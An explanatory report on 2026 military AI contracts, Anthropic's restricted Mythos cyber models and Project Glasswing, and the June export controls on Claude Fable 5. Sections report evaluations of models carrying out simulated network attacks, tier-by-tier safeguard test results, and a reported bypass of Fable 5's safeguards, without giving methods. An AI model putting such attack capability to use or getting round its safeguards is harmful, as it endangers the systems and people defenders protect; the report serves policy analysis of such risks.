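Google reached its classified agreement in the last week of April. The published accounts of its terms come from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from one anonymous source and that Google has never confirmed the specific terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source separately confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use".

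| Term | OpenAI, in published excerpts | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | Contract forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | The model "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight and control |
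| Safeguards | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |
| Military decisions | No veto in the excerpts; OpenAI can terminate for a breach | Google has no right to veto lawful decisions |

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" may express only a hope. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He also read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

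Under Google's reported terms, the Army office in the example above would face no firm ban, and it could get any filter changed. Its lawyers would still have to find the request lawful, but the law is weakest on that question.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That seems right, but the evidence is lopsided. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and Bullock warned that other parts of its contract might undermine them. The public knows even less about SpaceX's terms. Albergotti reported that in the earlier talks over unclassified work, Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI offered the Pentagon the same ChatGPT that everyone else uses.

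In a statement carried by 9to5Google, Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". According to Tom's Hardware, the company also withdrew in February from a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Declining a project gives a lab more certain control than a clause it cannot enforce, but only over its own involvement.

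### Employees' objections

Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing the classified deal when news of it leaked. By early May around 1,000 had signed, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, who spoke anonymously to Nolan. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

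The anonymous researcher accepted that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone today, but worried that the terms agreed for them would set a precedent that would be hard to tighten once later models could do much more. The researcher also complained that Google had never clearly told staff it was negotiating, and that employees could not see or verify how the military would use their work.

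Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. In 2018, a similar protest had led it to leave Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining position and that Google had closed many of the internal forums where they had organised. Google's rivals had also signed, so refusing would have set it apart, as it had Anthropic.

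OpenAI faced a customer boycott and dissent from its employees, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman publicly apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The March amendment gave critics some of what they wanted on surveillance. The protest at Google does not appear to have changed any terms.

### Deployment and Congress

By September the new suppliers had taken over about 90% of Claude's classified work, according to an estimate by Michael quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said the work on Maven and other Palantir software had moved "months ago", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements, and he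 gave no test results.

ChatGPT is therefore now part of a system that commanders use to choose targets. This alone does not cross any of OpenAI's three red lines, as long as a person makes the decision. Those red lines, like Anthropic's limits, would not have prevented the Minab strike.

Congress had not written any of these limits into law by early December. The proposal that had advanced furthest was in the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would make the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

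The draft would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it for nuclear targeting. It would not require a person to approve every conventional strike, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The testing rules might be hard to carry out because the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds from the office that would do much of the work.

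A law of this kind would strengthen OpenAI's contract without renegotiation, because the weapons clause applies wherever the law requires human control. It would also bind the Pentagon no matter which lab's model it used, including an open-weight one.

Some campaigners wanted more. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that an operator with less time may become a rubber stamp, Axios reported. Five seconds might be enough to notice an obvious mistake on a screen, but not to find out that a building has become a school. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust limits in the bill.

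The House passed its version on 22 July. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. It still needed final votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

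## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: AI for government cyber defence

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, one of its agencies was trying out Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

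### Why the same skill helps both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as read other people's files. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake, and a patch is the corrected code. Defenders and attackers both start by searching for vulnerabilities, then defenders write patches and attackers write exploits. Defenders can also use a working exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real.

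A request to search a program for flaws looks much the same whoever sends it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company blocks most cybersecurity work on the models it sells to everyone.

The argument for giving defenders the model first is that they need time to patch. Once someone finds a flaw, the developer has to write and test a patch, and then every hospital and bank that runs the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has not yet patched, so if both sides got the model on the same day, attackers would probably benefit sooner. A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and it ends when someone else releases a similarly capable model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have such models within six to twelve months.

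### Membership and terms

Glasswing began on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Members could scan their own software and open-source code, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could.

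On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

From August, business customers could also use Mythos 5, the successor model, to scan code they owned. They received a list of flaws and suggested patches but could not talk to the model, so they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access.

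In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for vetted security professionals. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes the three tiers of the combined Cyber Verification Program.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
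| Red Team | The above, plus authorised test attacks | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of these limits on 50 simulated attack tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt for a user outside the programme. They blocked 46 in the Defense tier and none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Safety above the lowest tier therefore depends mainly on Anthropic admitting the right organisations and on those organisations protecting their accounts.

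### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also included a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have patched both.

Within weeks, members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

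By October, members had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some members answered its survey. The totals include verified flaws whether or not they have been fixed. Members rarely publish the details because attackers would read them, so outsiders can't check most of the 129,000.

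More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities it has reported to the volunteers and foundations that maintain the code. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

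By that date, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities and knew of patches for 97, according to figures copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic pointed out that developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that most of that time remained. It also admitted that it was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

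The 90 days have since passed for those early reports, and still few of the findings have been fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings as of 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the numbers "damning". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it competes for some of the same attention as Glasswing.

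Garrity's ratio of 217 fixes to 37,966 findings understates the rate of patching. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 patches. The 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in a separate public ledger. Most of the 37,966 findings are also candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported to anyone, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. Anthropic had reported 5,087, of which maintainers had patched about one in eight, up from one in sixteen in May. Many of the reports are recent, so maintainers have had little time to act on them.

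Other parts of the critique hold up. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Garrity thinks there are so many duplicates because findings wait so long that someone else reports them first. Anthropic also began sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the checking from a well-funded company to volunteers.

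Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. New flaws are hard to find in curl because security researchers have examined its code unusually thoroughly, but rejecting a false report takes a maintainer as long there as on any other project.

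Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the programme. Attackers use only a small share of all published flaws, so the figure is weak evidence for either explanation.

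Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using an ordinary public model. They had the staff to do it, whereas open-source projects lack people to check reports and write patches. A tool that is better at finding flaws makes that shortage worse.

### How large the jump in ability was

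The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos Preview in April. It began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier.

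The institute then ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, but a later version of the model completed it.

These networks were easier than real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. It would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

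In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and separated two skills that people in the debate had treated as one. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On that combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a plausible range of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

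The gain in finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million of free computing for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it.

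That conclusion supports Anthropic's caution, since the clearest improvement was in the skill attackers need most. But it also suggests that defenders outside the programme were at less of a disadvantage than the publicity implied, because cheaper public models could already find plenty of flaws for them to fix.

Mythos Preview's lead did not last long. On CyScenarioBench, a set of attack tasks that a model has to carry out from start to finish, it completed 29%. In October, Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, completed 34 out of 50, or 68%. The two runs may not have used identical tasks, but the gap is wide. Anthropic had first kept the public from using this skill by withholding Mythos Preview entirely. Six months after Glasswing began, it was relying on safeguards instead.

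### The NSA, CISA and the classified test

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was using Mythos Preview by April, according to two sources cited by Axios. One of them said others in the Pentagon were using it too.

The NSA first used Claude Mythos to scan its own systems and then to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. It later began to explore using the model for attacks. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. It is not clear whether the NSA has used Mythos in a live operation.

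Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, so this would not have crossed either of the limits in the contract dispute. It fits less well with Glasswing, which Anthropic presented as an effort to use the model for defence. Offence and defence can also conflict. When an agency finds a flaw in Microsoft's software, it can tell Microsoft, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy.

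The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, banks and power plants, was not among the organisations with access to Mythos Preview in April, Axios reported, though Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its staff. It received full access in June but without clear instructions from the White House on how to use it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

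By July a CISA team was scanning federal code with Mythos and had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report cited in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026). Reuters’ sources did not say how serious the flaws were or which agencies had them. The agencies own this code, so they don't depend on volunteers to repair it.

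Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, told Axios that the command was building systems that could swap one supplier's model for another, "no politics". That looks prudent after the argument over Claude. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that he even allowed for operators who might want an open-source Chinese model.

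At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Later that month, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, carried in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together on classified systems, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. This did not mean, the official said, that it had exploited them in that time.

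The official's account is safer to rely on, because Warner was repeating what someone had told him, and "found a way in" can easily become "broke in" in the retelling. A foreign attacker would also have to reach the classified networks first, and neither account explains what access the testers gave the model. Even the official's more limited account is worrying, because it means the people who run those networks had missed flaws that the model could find in an afternoon.

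### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber tools. Alongside GPT-5.5, it developed GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, and began testing it with selected partners. Its trusted-access programme, like Anthropic's, vets applicants for these capabilities. The main difference in the spring was that OpenAI released its general model and restricted the specialised one, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

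Outside testing suggested that GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI's review of the general GPT-5.5 put that model well behind Mythos. Epoch AI explains that some earlier comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

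GPT-5.5's release did not set off a wave of successful attacks, and sceptics cite this as evidence that the alarm over Mythos was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes him and other practitioners who agreed.

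The two schemes also give the labs commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete on talent and data, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that a lab turns down may lose customers to one that the lab admits.

### Which allies had access, and when

Britain was the first ally to get access to Mythos Preview. Its AI Security Institute tested the model in April, and the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute. The Financial Times reported in June that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were in the expanded programme, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

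There is little evidence that governments in Asia had the model. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push with Project Glasswing Expansion* lists three South Korean companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, among the reported participants. They are private firms, so their membership does not show that the South Korean government had the model. Anthropic did not name the 15 or more countries in its June announcement, so it is unclear whether Japan was one of them.

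| By (2026) | Who had access | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| April | NSA | Scanning its own systems |
| April | US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Reportedly testing the model |
| April | Britain | Testing, and use by cyber agencies through the AI Security Institute |
| June | CISA | Full access, then scans of federal code |
| June | NATO and ENISA | Reported members of the expanded programme |
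| June | Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom | Reported members; no government body named |

Access to one version did not guarantee access to the next. Before October, Anthropic had given only some vetted American organisations access to Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. An ally that joined in June may therefore have had an older model than its American counterparts for part of the year.

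EU institutions openly demanded access in the spring, when only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations. They wanted it because European hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as American ones, and an agency that has never seen what the model can do has to rely on a foreign company to tell it how urgently to patch. The June expansion partly met the demand. Ten days later, US export controls led to an 18-day worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models.

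The question of who decides on access to frontier AI was therefore fresh when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes allies as frustrated by sudden changes in American policy. The White House had also limited OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved US firms. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

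Little of this was on the official agenda. An official told Politico before the summit that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and predicted that they would talk on the sidelines instead. A US State Department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but allies will find that hard if the US government will not say in advance who may have them.

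An ally that wants Claude Mythos now has to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government, and no ally has a formal part in the decision. In April Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and Britain had the model before America's own civilian cyber agency did. The US government gained influence over the following months. Anthropic says it worked with the government on the June expansion, the export controls showed that officials could overrule the company, and since October the two have vetted the top tier together.

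### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies issued a rare joint statement. They expected frontier models to transform offensive cyber capabilities within months and told leaders to "act now". They also urged companies to use AI in their own defence (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*).

The Financial Times objected that the statement described an arms race between attackers and their targets without making clear what the governments were doing. The objection is stronger because the agencies published their advice during the shutdown, when companies in all five countries could not use two of the most capable models available. Still, most of the measures that protect a company from such attacks, such as installing updates quickly and limiting who can log in, do not need a frontier model.

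### Restricted or broad access

Restricting Mythos Preview in April was reasonable. The model's clearest advance was in building exploits, and Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing it. A mistaken release would have been impossible to undo, and waiting a few months did only modest harm if other models could already find many of the flaws.

The case for restricting access to Mythos weakens with time. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, attackers can use other tools while a small clinic outside the programme has no access to Mythos. Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies that had their own security teams and needed help less than most organisations. Anthropic says that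 hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

When a model is broadly available, its safeguards can interrupt ordinary programmers' work. A stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced in July flags harmless coding requests more often, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Looser safeguards would reduce these interruptions but let more attackers through.

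A scanning service that returns only flaws and patches avoids much of this trade-off, and allied governments could use it without direct access to a model that writes exploits. A list of unpatched flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the service has to check that customers own the code they submit. An agency such as ENISA that wants to learn what attackers will soon be able to do will still need direct access to test the model.

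Neither kind of access produces patches by itself. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but like the $100 million at the launch, it is paid in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for more scanning and for draft patches, but someone still has to review those patches, and only the $4 million in donations could pay for a maintainer's time.

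## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter conveying the order, and a US official confirmed that his department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Some reports mistakenly named the State Department, which licenses arms exports, as the source.

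### How export law reaches a model on a server

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian products that also have military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations that cover physical goods such as chips, but also software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product.

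Most export controls work through published lists, which exporters can check to see whether they need a licence to send a product to a given destination. BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

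Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled drawings to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, that counts as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Lutnick's letter used these powers very broadly, requiring a licence before Anthropic transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to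 national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis for worrying that the models might reach those services, but says it was unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world on that basis.

Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. If the Canadian in Texas asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs in a data centre and the Canadian receives an answer, but not the weights or source code. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control unless technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests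 that many lawmakers thought BIS did not already have that power.

The government's best reply is that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same logic, the chance that someone will distil a model should not make ordinary use of it an export.

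The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the government's authority plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. But he wrote before the text of the letter was public, and the letter controlled the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers. His argument would therefore support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent.

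The law fits model weights much better, because anyone who has them can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including some of the people it needed to fix the problem.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has developers in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

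### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing members for cyber defence.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. In his letter, which reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

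Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Many people reach a model through another company's software, so asking users for a passport would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that businesses would have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to the models.

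Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

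| Date | Decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small group of Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign access | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | No customers | Over 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

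Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, under the letter of 30 June, neither model needed a licence any longer. Yet Anthropic said the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access to Mythos 5 for its other partners at home and abroad. Some allied cyber defenders may therefore have waited longer than 18 days to regain access.

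Fable 5 probably came back without a system for verifying nationality, although SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that it had one. Anthropic's account describes a new classifier but no nationality checks, which the company would not have needed once the licence requirement ended.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so the government's case comes from what officials and their allies said elsewhere. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown that Fable 5's guardrails could fail, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, saying that the model had to stay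 locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

The concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic had withheld the earlier Mythos Preview from the public, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If those safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account could use Mythos 5, the restricted model.

Anthropic denied that anything like that had happened. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the reported bypass as narrow and says the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. The company argued that no lab can build safeguards that never fail, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In later tests, it found that weaker models could do what the report described, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi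 K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can obtain.

If Kimi K2.7 had the same capabilities, cutting off access to Fable 5 did little to keep those capabilities from China's military intelligence services. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

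Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Even so, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, judging by what is public. Its refusal to pause is harder to defend. Officials had only days to judge a report from a credible source, and a short voluntary pause while both sides examined the evidence might have prevented the longer shutdown.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained the new classifier and promised to give government evaluators access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's staff will work beside the evaluators, and the company will supply computing power for the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.

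These are public promises rather than a published agreement. Anthropic did not say how many days the early access would last or what would happen if evaluators objected to a release. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating would depend on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, the two sides might have settled much of the June argument in a day or two, because they disagreed mainly about severity.

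### What allies lost

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost the offer days later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the Glasswing participants that lost access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Several companies kept the older Mythos Preview, and two American ones, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed this.

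Most businesses lost less than some coverage suggested. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work and found it disabled. But the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily, and they could still use Claude Opus 4.8. The order hurt cyber defenders more, because they lost Mythos 5, the strongest model available to them for finding security flaws.

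Allied leaders were alarmed mainly by how easily the United States had imposed the controls. Britain asked the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the controls mattered for defence because the most capable models are now used in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the danger of relying on a single model provider to the 2008 financial crisis.

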